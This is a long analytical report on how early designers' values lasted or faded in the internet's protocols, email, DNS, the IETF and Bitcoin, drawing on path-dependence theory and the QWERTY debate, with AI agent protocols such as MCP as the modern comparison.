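# How early participants shape the lasting norms of technical infrastructure

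## The question, the five cases and what counts as a norm that lasted

Computers on different networks can exchange data because they follow the same protocols, which are rules that fix the format of the data and how systems exchange it. Small groups of researchers wrote the internet's main protocols in the 1970s and 1980s, largely for one another, and billions of people now depend on their choices. In this report, an early participant is anyone who helped design, run or govern a system before it came into wide use. The question is which of the early participants' values lasted, which faded, and how.

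Few early participants were planning for the long term. For *Instability and internet design*, Braman (2016) read nearly 750 documents from the first decade of internet design and found designers in 1971 hoping for protocols that could last at least a couple of years.

The question has come back because companies are now writing protocols for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling on other software. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that today's decisions about these protocols will shape who benefits, who bears the risks and who gets a say. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. They cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months later, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. The comparison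 is loose, since an MCP server is a lightweight program and an early internet host was a computer an institution had to buy. Still, if early choices become harder to change with use, the people writing agent protocols may have much less time to revisit theirs than the internet's designers had.

Researchers have also begun to measure who runs the new infrastructure. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to MCP servers. The index is the sum of the squares of all market shares, so it rises as a few operators come to dominate. Earlier studies had similarly measured concentration in web hosting and the internet's naming system.

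Bucknall and colleagues concede an obvious weakness in the parallel. Public money funded the internet's protocols over decades, while companies have built the agent protocols in months, for commercial reasons.

### How a design choice can work as a norm

A standard is a specification that many parties follow, whether it became one through official approval or wide use. Official approval alone can have little effect. In the 1980s, the European Community and vendors including IBM endorsed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a protocol suite that formal international bodies developed and that competed with the internet's protocols. The OSI suite almost disappeared from use. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email that ran on the internet protocols they meant to replace.

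A value is a goal that participants say the system should serve, such as openness or privacy. A norm is a rule of conduct or design that participants expect one another to follow, written or not. Design choices count as norms because they make some behaviour easy and other behaviour hard, whatever a later user thinks of the goal behind them.

The clearest illustration comes from David Clark of MIT, who chaired one of the internet's early coordinating boards. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven goals in order of importance. The first was survival, meaning that communication had to continue when networks or the gateways between them failed. The last was accountability for the use of resources. Clark traced the order to the military setting, since in wartime one cares more about getting resources working than about who pays for them, and added that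 designers of a commercial network would have put each of these goals at the opposite end of the list. The order affected the design. One of the project's ground rules was that gateways should keep no information about the individual flows of data passing through them, which kept them simple and made recovery from failures easier. An operator who later wanted to charge by the conversation would find no record of conversations in the gateway, whether or not they shared the founders' priorities.

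Clark's list should be treated with some care as evidence because it was written about fifteen years after the first proposal. Clark acknowledged that the first paper did not particularly emphasize the datagram, the self-contained packet that became the defining feature of the Internet Protocol. Some "founding values" may therefore have become important only later. Later participants can also inherit what early ones left out. In comments added in 2013, Clark found it odd that the word "security" never came up in the 1988 list.

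Braman goes further and treats the early engineers as policy-makers. One of their design criteria was that the network should serve people with the slowest connections and simplest equipment as well as those with the best, which Braman regards as essentially a constitutional principle. The engineers' Requests for Comments (RFCs), a numbered series of notes that Steve Crocker, then at UCLA, started in 1969, support this reading because they came to include policy as well as technical specifications. Postel and Reynolds (1984), in *Domain Requirements*, set out what an organisation needed to obtain a new internet domain, and labelled the memo an official policy statement of the internet's coordinating board and its military funder. Braman also claims that the norms of the first decade were "path determinative" for later decisions. That claim is harder to accept on this evidence alone, because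 documents from 1969 to 1979 can show what the designers wanted but not whether it survived.

Norms of this kind also have limits, because most internet standards are voluntary and a design binds people only as far as departing from it puts them at a disadvantage. For example, the designers of the chat protocol XMPP intended users of different services to be able to talk to each other, but several of the largest operators switched that off. Nottingham uses this case in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, an RFC that gives his own views, to argue that a decentralised design makes decentralised use possible but doesn't guarantee it.

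### The five cases

TCP/IP is the pair of protocols that carries data across the internet. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses and forwards packets, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts them in order and recovers lost ones. Robert Kahn introduced the underlying idea at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in 1972, and brought in Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, the following spring. *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), the participants' own account, says that DARPA paid three teams to build the protocol, at Stanford, the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and University College London. Within about a year they had three versions that worked together. DARPA's existing network, the ARPANET, switched over on 1 January 1983. The US National Science Foundation then made TCP/IP mandatory on its academic network, on which it spent $200 million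 between 1986 and 1995.

Email between computers began with Ray Tomlinson, a programmer at BBN, the company the Defense Department had hired to build the ARPANET. *The First Email Message* places his tinkering with the program in 1971, while Leiner and colleagues date it to March 1972. Nobody had commissioned a mail service, and the early contributors were a small, loosely connected group. One of them, Dave Crocker, was a psychology undergraduate whom the ARPANET group at UCLA had hired for technical editing. In *A history of e-mail*, Crocker traces today's "open systems" practices to the collaborative culture there. A decade later, Postel (1982) published the rules for passing mail between servers in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (SMTP).

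The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that machines use. Before DNS, a single office at the Stanford Research Institute kept every name in one text file, which every computer on the network copied. *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1983) proposed replacing the file with a distributed database in which local administrators managed their own portions. Mockapetris was the specification's only named author, and DARPA supported the work. *Development of the Domain Name System* (Mockapetris and Dunlap, 1988) reported that by 1988 the new system held over 20,000 host names, compared with about 5,500 in the old file. The same Stanford office still managed all the top-level domains that did not belong to countries.

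The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open body that develops most internet protocols, so this case concerns norms of conduct more than norms of design. Its first meeting, in San Diego in January 1986, drew 21 researchers, all funded by the US government. According to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a sister body, the IETF's first chair came from the Defense Data Network. Twenty years later, in *IETF*, Bradner (2006) counted four of the 21 as still very active and remarked that the organisation had never existed as a legal entity. Attendance peaked at 2,800 in December 2000 and then fell to around 1,200 a meeting, according to The Register (2016). The IETF (2026) now counts nearly 8,000 participants, most of whom work by email and online.

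Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared ledger without a central bank. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched it on 3 January 2009. Miners run computers that compete to add entries to the ledger, and the winners receive new coins. *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (2022) grouped addresses by owner and found that only 64 agents mined most of the bitcoin created before the price reached one dollar, in February 2011. No public agency is known to have paid for the start. Miners bought their own machines and electricity and received coins in return.

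| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The ARPANET links four computers; the RFC series begins |
| 1971–72 | Tomlinson sends mail between computers |
| 1974 | Cerf and Kahn publish the design of TCP |
| 1981–82 | Specifications for IP, TCP and SMTP appear |
| 1983 | The ARPANET switches to TCP/IP; Mockapetris publishes the DNS |
| 1986 | The IETF meets for the first time |
| 1988 | The Morris worm, a self-copying program, disables over 6,000 computers |
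| 1991 | The World Wide Web makes its debut |
| 1995 | The US stops funding the NSFNET backbone; limits on commercial traffic end |
| 2009 | Bitcoin starts |
| 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| 2025 | Google releases Agent2Agent, a protocol between agents; Anthropic donates MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation |
| 2026 | The US standards institute, NIST, launches an AI Agent Standards Initiative |

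The five cases are not independent. Four of them share a funder, a research community and some of the same people. Jon Postel, for example, wrote the mail specification, co-wrote the domain policy, edited the RFCs and administered protocol numbers until his death in 1998. A value that appears in all four might therefore reflect one group's habits more than any general law about infrastructure. Bitcoin is a useful comparison because it came from outside that group. All five systems also succeeded, so we can learn little from them about the early choices that made other systems fail.

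### Three levels of persistence

In the later cases, we check at three levels whether a value lasted, because people can praise a value in speeches without following it in practice.

One is what people say, such as mottoes, mission statements and the reasons participants give in arguments. Clark told an IETF meeting in 1992 that its members believed in "rough consensus and running code", and engineers still repeat the phrase. But words are easy to preserve, and early participants may remember events as neater than they were.

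Another is the rules and the design, meaning specifications, written procedures and software. These can be checked by comparing old documents with new ones. Mockapetris and Dunlap, for instance, judged the DNS specifications of 1988 quite similar to the 1983 originals. This is the right kind of test, although it covers only five years.

The remaining level is the effect on users: who can join, who can shut them out, and what happens to their messages or money. Finding these effects usually requires measurement. Outside forces such as economies of scale and national law have most of their influence at this level.

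Persistence at any of these levels doesn't show why a rule lasted. It may survive through lock-in, where changing course would be a greater burden than any single party will accept, or through imprinting, the lasting mark that founding conditions leave on an organisation. It may also survive because each new generation finds it useful and would have adopted it anyway.

### A worked example: is email still open?

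People still widely endorse the value that anyone should be able to run a part of the system. Nottingham calls the absence of any single point of control one of the internet's defining features, and describes keeping it that way as a widely espoused goal. Email's design still allows this. In SMTP, mail transfer agents route messages, and anybody may set up one of these servers without approval from a central machine.

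In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) used public DNS records to see where popular domains receive their mail. In 2016, 44.6% of the domains that accepted mail ran their own server; by July 2026, 22.4% did. Google handled 21.8% and Microsoft 16.8%, while the next named provider had 1.9%. Spam is part of the reason. Filtering it has made a private server laborious to run, and Nottingham notes that small operators have little recourse when a large provider rejects their mail.

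How bad this is depends on which domains one counts. Berezin, who works for a marketing firm, switched from one list of popular sites to another in 2022, which may account for some of the ten-year fall, although the decline continued within the newer list, by half a percentage point in the final month. An earlier study by Alex Liu and colleagues, covering 2017 to 2021, found that Google had 28.5% of popular domains and Microsoft 10.8%, as cited in *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024). Their combined share is slightly higher than the one Berezin found five years later, so comparing studies with different samples can mislead about the trend. Within their own sample, Liu and colleagues saw both companies gain ground, according to UC San Diego's *Who's Got Your Mail?*. GoDaddy led among smaller domains, with 29%. Across some 30 million domains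 of every size, *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) puts Google at 12.0% and Microsoft at 9.6%.

Whether openness has lasted in email depends on what openness means. The principle that anyone may run a server survives in the words and the design, and in a weakened form in practice. The principle that no small group should hold power over other people's mail has fared much worse in practice, although two firms with 38.6% of popular domains still fall short of Nottingham's definition of centralisation, which requires exclusive control by one entity or a small group. The design still protects some people more than others. A company with its own domain can move to another provider by editing one DNS record and keep all its addresses, while someone whose address ends in gmail.com has to give it up to switch.

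## Why early events can decide later outcomes

Mail servers still exchange messages under a protocol that Postel wrote in 1982. The usual explanation for this kind of survival is path dependence, in which early events change the later outcome because each step reinforces the next. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s by studying typewriters, railways and car engines. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur, both at Stanford, supplied most of the theory.

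### The Pólya urn

The simplest model is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another ball of the same colour. The chance of drawing red always equals red's current share of the balls, so each red draw makes the next one more likely.

If the first three draws are all red, which happens one time in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), the urn holds 4 red balls out of 5, and the chance of another red is 80%. If the same three draws come from an urn that started with 500 balls of each colour, it holds 503 red out of 1,003, and the chance of another red is still about 50%. The urns follow the same rule and differ only in how many balls they started with. Red's lead is also more likely to last in the small urn, where red has a 15/16 (about 94%) chance of holding a long-run majority,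 compared with about 54% in the large one.

This urn doesn't produce a monopoly, though. Red's share settles at some value, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One colour takes over completely only if being ahead brings a more than proportional advantage. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues about a more general kind of urn. If the returns to being ahead increase without bound, one colour's share approaches 100% with probability one, but nobody can tell beforehand which colour it will be. So evidence that early events shifted a system's share of users doesn't show that they locked everyone in.

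### Arthur's model of adoption

Arthur replaced the balls with people making choices, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Users arrive one at a time and pick technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them benefit when others use the same technology.

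Take a user who prefers B. Before counting anyone else, B is worth b to this user and A is worth a. Each existing user of a technology then adds s to its value. The user therefore compares b + s·n(B) with a + s·n(A), where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each one, and switches to A when

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a)/s.

If the preference for B is worth 4 and each existing user adds 0.5, the threshold is a lead of 4/0.5 = 8 users. Once A is more than 8 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. Every later arrival then chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

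Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as the gambler's ruin problem. Suppose the users who prefer A have a threshold of the same size, and indifferent users stick with their favourite. Lock-in then takes 81 arrivals on average. A chance lead of three users for A raises its probability of winning from one half to two thirds. If each existing user adds only 0.25, the threshold doubles to 16 and the average wait rises to 289 arrivals. Early participants therefore have longer to change course when compatibility matters less to users.

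Arthur used the phrase "historical small events" for whatever an observer does not know, which in this model is the order of arrival. As an example, Arthur described an island where cars have just appeared and drivers have not settled on a side of the road. A dog running into the road at the right moment might determine which side they choose. When a technology becomes less attractive as it becomes more popular, for example because demand raises the price of its inputs, small events average out and the two technologies share the market.

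In a variant of the model, everyone can end up worse off. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adopters. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody tries B, even though B would give a higher payoff once more than thirty people had adopted it.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that users consider only what a technology offers today, that they can't wait, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Arthur also notes that both technologies may survive if the benefits of popularity level off. The assumption about ownership and promotion only partly fits the internet. No company owned TCP/IP, but public agencies funded and promoted it, so its early lead had little to do with who happened to arrive first.

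### The dispute over QWERTY

David's example of path dependence was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of an early machine by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington's mechanics finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs already avoided jams by other means. One rival layout, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY.

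David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout from the start, and their skill was useful only on keyboards with the same layout. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to train on QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists already knew.

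David went further and called QWERTY "the wrong system". The main evidence for this came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a keyboard patented by August Dvorak supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes how they found a copy of the Navy study through a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation after several major libraries had failed to produce one. The study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 given further training on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups differently. For the QWERTY group, it used the average of the first four tests as the starting score and the average of the last four as the final score, which alone cut the measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on the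 keyboard named after him, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment.

A test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. This experiment was better, but it was also small. Because the typists already knew QWERTY, the results are much stronger evidence about whether such typists should switch than about which layout would suit a beginner.

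Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that QWERTY won by accident. Typing contests were common, though popular histories credit QWERTY's success to a single one in Cincinnati in 1888, which a touch typist won on a Remington. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a rival machine, the Caligraph. If QWERTY beat serious competitors, perhaps it was good enough.

The economic historian Puffert, who has taken David's side, argues in the survey *Path Dependence* that this criticism misses David's main argument, which was about typing instruction and gave the contest only a modest role. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that makers of other keyboards could have offered training with their machines, but they give no evidence that this happened in the years that mattered. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10%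 less efficient than the alternatives, compared with 2 to 6% in the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer. Even so, Puffert accepts that switching now would not be worthwhile.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 to see whether people would stay with an inferior product, and none did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). That counts against the idea that markets easily get stuck with inferior products, although a laboratory can't reproduce decades of accumulated skill and equipment. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) still faults David's article for entrenching misconceptions in many readers' minds.

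The ten-day figure, at least, deserves no weight. David's account of how QWERTY spread is stronger because it depends only on an early lead in trained typists, not on Dvorak's keyboard being much better.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the disagreement about path dependence comes from people using the term for different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three of these claims and illustrates each with an imagined version of the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats.

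| Degree | Claim | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, and nobody loses by it | The formats were equally good and chance picked VHS |
| Second | The choice proves inferior, but nobody could have known at the time | Beta turned out better in ways early buyers couldn't foresee |
| Third | People knew of a better option that was within reach, and still didn't get it | Most buyers preferred Beta but didn't know that others did too |

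Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS won the real contest with Betamax because its tapes ran longer. They accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are common, but think the third is rare because somebody could usually profit by fixing the mistake. The owner of a better technology could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money once it had spread. An open protocol has no owner to do this, so the remedy is weaker there, although a government or a large company can subsidize adoption instead.

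In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) objects that this reasoning is circular, since it rules out market failure by assuming that markets would correct it. He also asks why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that the outcome was close to the best available. That's a fair complaint, but it leaves both sides without a measurement of how close the outcome was.

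Puffert describes a case close to the third degree. British railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected them, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced most of the fleet. Nobody has estimated the cost of changing those property rights earlier, so even this example is open to dispute.

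The first degree is enough for the question of which early choices lasted. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a much clearer example than QWERTY. George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Over half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge. Many engineers today would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would justify conversion.

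### Imprinting and the three phases of a path

David and Arthur were mostly explaining markets. Imprinting is a competing theory for norms of conduct inside an organisation. Researchers usually trace it to work published in 1965 by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) summarises imprinting as the idea that every organisation takes on features of its surroundings while it is being founded and tends to keep them. On this view, the IETF, which began as a meeting of government-funded researchers, would keep some of the habits of a research group long after commercial engineers had joined.

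Their own theory, which they first published in 2009, has three phases.

1. **Preformation.** People have a fairly wide choice, although history makes some options likelier than others. They can still reverse what they decide.
2. **Formation.** One choice sets off a process that feeds on itself. A shared rule becomes more useful as more people follow it, practices come to depend on one another, people get better at what they repeat, and they choose what they expect others to choose. Alternatives become steadily harder to adopt.
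3. **Lock-in.** The organisation can no longer leave the path, though it usually has room for small variations. This may do no harm until circumstances change, as they did for Kodak and Polaroid when photography became digital.

Imprinting theory explains a norm as a trait present from the founding and predicts that every organisation has some traits of this kind, whereas path dependence explains it as the result of a process that most organisations never go through. Path dependence would be the better explanation if an organisation's early minutes showed members seriously considering alternatives and later ones showed them giving up on change because too much had come to depend on the existing rule. Imprinting would fit better if members had followed the rule from the first meeting and it never became more useful as the group grew. The theories can also be combined, since Sydow and colleagues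 allow that earlier imprints make some choices likelier in the first phase of path dependence.

### Why a design can outlast the value behind it

Increasing returns explain why designs last, but don't by themselves explain why the values behind them do. In Arthur's formula, users gain from the number of other people on the same technology, and the designer's reasons for building it are not included. Sholes wanted his layout to reduce typewriter jams, and computer keyboards still use it although the machines that jammed are long gone.

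The same can happen to a protocol. People adopt it because others use it, and they don't have to share its authors' goals or even know about them. A value spreads with the protocol only to the extent that the design makes people act on it, as Clark's gateways did by making billing harder. Email's design, by contrast, doesn't stop people from handing their mail to Google or Microsoft.

Some norms may have increasing returns of their own. Under rough consensus, a chair judges without a vote whether objections have been answered. If everyone at a meeting expects to decide this way, a newcomer who demands a vote will fail and does better to learn the local method. David (1994) argues more generally, in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction. David also compares an organisation's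 codes and channels of information to long-lasting machinery.

That works well for procedures but less well for a goal such as privacy, because a company can often gain by ignoring the goal while everyone else respects it. Such a goal is likely to need other support, such as a written rule, a group that picks like-minded successors, or newcomers who copy what they see. Researchers have tested this kind of copying in experiments. Sydow and colleagues add that self-reinforcement can come from emotions, biases in thinking or internal politics as well as from material benefits. They also point out that even a locked-in pattern would fade if people stopped reproducing it, so a long-lived norm always has current supporters, whose reasons may differ from the founders'.

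### How to tell founder influence from other causes

If a value that the founders held is still in force forty years later, their influence is one possible explanation, but several others would leave much the same record.

Survivorship bias is the most obvious problem, since all five cases here are successes. If the designers of most early networks said they valued openness, the designers of the successful ones would have said so too, even if openness had no effect on their success. Or openness may have helped these networks succeed. It would then have lasted because it was useful, and other founders might have adopted it too. To find out, a researcher would have to list the protocols that competed for the same job, including failures such as OSI, and compare what their designers wanted. Arthur expected history to contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies that were as good as the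 winners. One of his examples is a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550. Failed protocols are easier to study than lost clocks because many left specifications.

The value may also have come from the funder, as the military setting of Clark's list suggests. If a funder demanded something, it should appear in contracts and calls for proposals before it appears in the designers' own papers, and other projects with the same funding should show it too. Another test is whether the value lasted after the funder left, which for the NSFNET backbone means after the US government withdrew in 1995. But a value that outlasts the funding could still be the funder's, preserved because the design had become too hard to change.

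If DARPA or a university picked founders because they already held suitable views, a different recruit would probably have made the same choices. Hiring records and the names of people who were passed over would help show whether this happened. Unplanned departures are better evidence of a founder's influence, because nobody chose their timing. If policy shifts after a founder dies and little else has changed, that person probably mattered. Jon Postel's death in 1998 looks like such a test for the DNS, but the US government was reorganising the system's management that same year, which makes the effect of his death hard to isolate.

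Memoirs pose a different problem because most are written by people whose systems succeeded, as with Clark and with Leiner and colleagues. Researchers can correct for this by finding the first dated statement of the value in memos, minutes or mailing lists from before anyone knew the outcome, and by reading the people who lost the argument. Later citations are a poor substitute for the original documents. Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that the modern authors who cited the Navy keyboard study had never read it.

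The hardest problem is that nobody can rerun the internet with different founders and compare the results. David doubts that anyone could convincingly simulate such an alternative and proposes the more modest method of studying moments when a system could have gone more than one way. The historian has to show that several paths were feasible, that each would have lasted once taken, and that nobody deliberately chose the long-run result. That result may have emerged from many separate decisions, or whoever decided may have given little weight to the consequences that interest us now.

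Stephenson's gauge meets both conditions, because a rival bid proposed a different gauge and Stephenson chose his out of habit. Railways also come close to the missing experiment, since different regions began with different gauges. Later lines nearly always used the same gauge as the lines they connected to, and Australia and Argentina still have three regional standards each. But the gauge shows only that a founder's choice can last, because Stephenson attached no particular value to it. Showing that a founder's values mattered would also require evidence that they decided the choice, such as a dated record of the founder rejecting a workable alternative because it was less open or less private.

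The global internet developed only once, so researchers can't observe how it would have turned out with different founders. The best substitute is to compare separate systems that did the same job under different founders. Except for Bitcoin, the cases in this report share too much background for that comparison. Even a complete archive might not allow researchers to separate the founders' influence from that of the people who chose and paid them.

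## TCP/IP and the cost of changing what everyone already uses

TCP/IP's designers left a clearer record of their priorities than most founders do. In the order that Clark gave in 1988, the internet had to:

1. keep communication going when networks or gateways fail;
2. support several types of service;
3. work over many kinds of network;
4. let different organisations manage different parts;
5. be cost effective;
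6. let people attach a computer with little effort;
7. account for the resources that people use.

All seven came after the basic aim of linking networks that already existed, such as the ARPANET and DARPA's packet radio network.

A reliable conversation between two computers needs a record of which packets have been sent and which have arrived, and the first goal determined where that record is kept. Some networks kept it in the switches along the way, and needed copies in case a switch failed. The internet's designers kept it only in the two computers at the ends. Clark called this "fate-sharing", because the record is lost only if the computer using it fails, when the record is no longer needed. This design was also much easier to build, but it required everyone to place more trust in the computers at the ends.

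The second goal led the designers to split one protocol into two. They had hoped that TCP could serve every purpose, but TCP resends whatever goes missing and makes later data wait for it. In a live conversation, the wait does more harm than the loss, since a listener can follow speech with a brief gap. So they moved basic packet delivery into IP and left TCP as an option for programs that need every byte. IP only needs the networks beneath it to carry packets of a reasonable size (perhaps 100 bytes or more) and deliver them fairly reliably, so it could run over telephone lines, satellites and amateur radio.

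The lower-priority goals were met less well. Someone typing on a remote computer could send 40 bytes of header with every one-byte character. Early designers gave very little attention to accounting for network use, and engineers were only beginning to consider it in 1988.

### One packet's journey

Suppose a computer at one university sends a file to a computer at another across three networks. TCP on the sending computer cuts the file into numbered pieces, and IP puts the destination address on each piece to form a packet. Software at every gateway reads the address, picks the next network, forwards the packet and keeps no record of it. Suppose the second gateway runs out of memory and drops the seventh packet. The receiving computer never acknowledges that packet, so after a while the sender sends it again, possibly by another route.

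The designers could have made every link guarantee delivery instead. Saltzer, Reed and Clark explain in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* why that wouldn't have been enough. Software at either end might miscopy a file, a computer's memory might have a passing fault, or one of the machines might crash halfway through the transfer. Perfect links would catch none of these errors, so a careful program has to check the finished file anyway. Extra checks inside the network can make transfers faster, but they can't replace that final check.

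Under the end-to-end principle, a job that only the computers at the ends can do completely belongs there, and help from the network is worthwhile only when it improves performance. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" applies the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypted the data, users would have to trust its operators with the keys.

The end-to-end principle got its name after engineers had built the system. Clark's 1988 paper doesn't mention it, although Clark had co-written the end-to-end paper a few years earlier. In 2013, Clark suggested that it may not yet have been clear in 1988 that end-to-end would become the accepted description. Engineers now treat it as a founding value, and it describes the early design well, but the reasons Clark gave in 1988 were that the network had to keep working through failures and support different types of service.

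### Why the designers left security out

The end-to-end principle was a reason to put encryption in the end computers, but the original protocols had no encryption anywhere and no way to verify where a packet came from. According to Bucknall and colleagues, around 1988 the researcher Steve Bellovin described how an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer and run commands on another machine without logging in.

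The usual explanation is that the early users trusted one another. According to the newsletter Keyed In, the designers didn't consider eavesdropping a likely threat because the network linked restricted systems at universities and research sites. Bucknall and colleagues quote a view from the period that a community of scholars shouldn't have to build high walls, which would obstruct the flow of information and which its members knew how to climb. Clark's paper fits this account. It discusses gateway failures in a network designed for the military but never mentions the possibility that an attack caused them.

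Trust can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the same circles were working on encryption. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), the historian Bradley Fidler describes a parallel network for the defence and intelligence communities. Design of its encryption system began in 1973, and the system was working by 1976. DARPA also paid BBN, the ARPANET's builder, for an encryption device that sat between a computer and the network. According to research by Fidler and Quinn DuPont, summarised in Yost's *Computer Security, Part 2*, this device set a pattern of putting cryptography at the network's edge.

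Secrecy was the main obstacle to sharing such tools. Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the most advanced techniques were secret, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Cerf started working with the NSA on a secure internet in 1975. But the only suitable equipment was classified, as he recalls in Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*.

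David Reed, who co-wrote the end-to-end paper, goes further. In a post that Boing Boing (2002) reproduced, he says that several early designers came from security research and tried to make the architecture secure, but that the NSA told DARPA it would take a very negative view of any such attempt. He was repeating someone else's account, about 25 years after the event. The political climate at the time makes the story plausible. In July 1977, for example, a letter to the IEEE, an engineers' society, warned that arms-export rules covered technical articles on encryption. This doesn't confirm that anyone threatened DARPA.

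The burden of building in security is harder to assess. Cryptography takes computing time, and every extra requirement would have made it harder to attach a machine. According to the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf has since suggested that the internet might not have grown as it did without its two original flaws, a shortage of addresses and a lack of secure transmission. As a founder, he has an obvious interest in believing this, and nobody can test it.

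Users trusted one another, so few asked for security, and little was available because of classification. The military did want it, but in 1983 it took its own computers off the ARPANET because it regarded the growing network as a risk, and the network lost the users with the strongest reason to press for security. By the time the Morris worm disabled about a tenth of all connected computers in November 1988, people outside the military already had a great deal of equipment running the insecure protocols.

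### How TCP/IP beat OSI

In 1975 an international group chaired by Cerf proposed a protocol based on datagrams to the committee that set telephone standards. The telecom engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky. They preferred "virtual circuits", which imitate a telephone call by setting up a connection before sending data. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts that Cerf then resigned and went to work with Kahn at DARPA, where they could develop protocols within a small community of contractors. Many of the group's other members joined OSI, the rival project that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) started in 1977.

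Even the US Defense Department, the internet's sponsor, accepted a recommendation in 1985 to move from TCP/IP towards OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered that all computers government agencies bought after August 1990 use OSI. OSI also had years to win over businesses, because the managers of the US-funded internet backbone didn't allow commercial traffic until 1992.

OSI, the rival to TCP/IP, wasted a lot of time. Any interested party could help write the standards, and delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978 with products and projects to protect. The computer engineers wanted datagrams and the telecom engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committees put both in the standards, which made OSI larger and more complicated. Delegates even argued over whether to write that people "will" or "should" comply with a standard. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI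 supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Russell concludes that OSI's openness contributed to its failure, which counts against the view that openness explains why the internet won.

US agencies paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California at Berkeley's version of Unix. When DARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol on 1 January 1983, its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Government money thus helped create TCP/IP's early installed base, meaning the equipment, software and users that depended on the protocol.

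*The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that wanted to connect their computers and then their networks. There was certainly demand. By Russell's figures, US revenue from computer communications rose from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988. Demand for networking doesn't explain why customers chose TCP/IP in particular, but start-ups needed something they could sell soon, and TCP/IP already worked.

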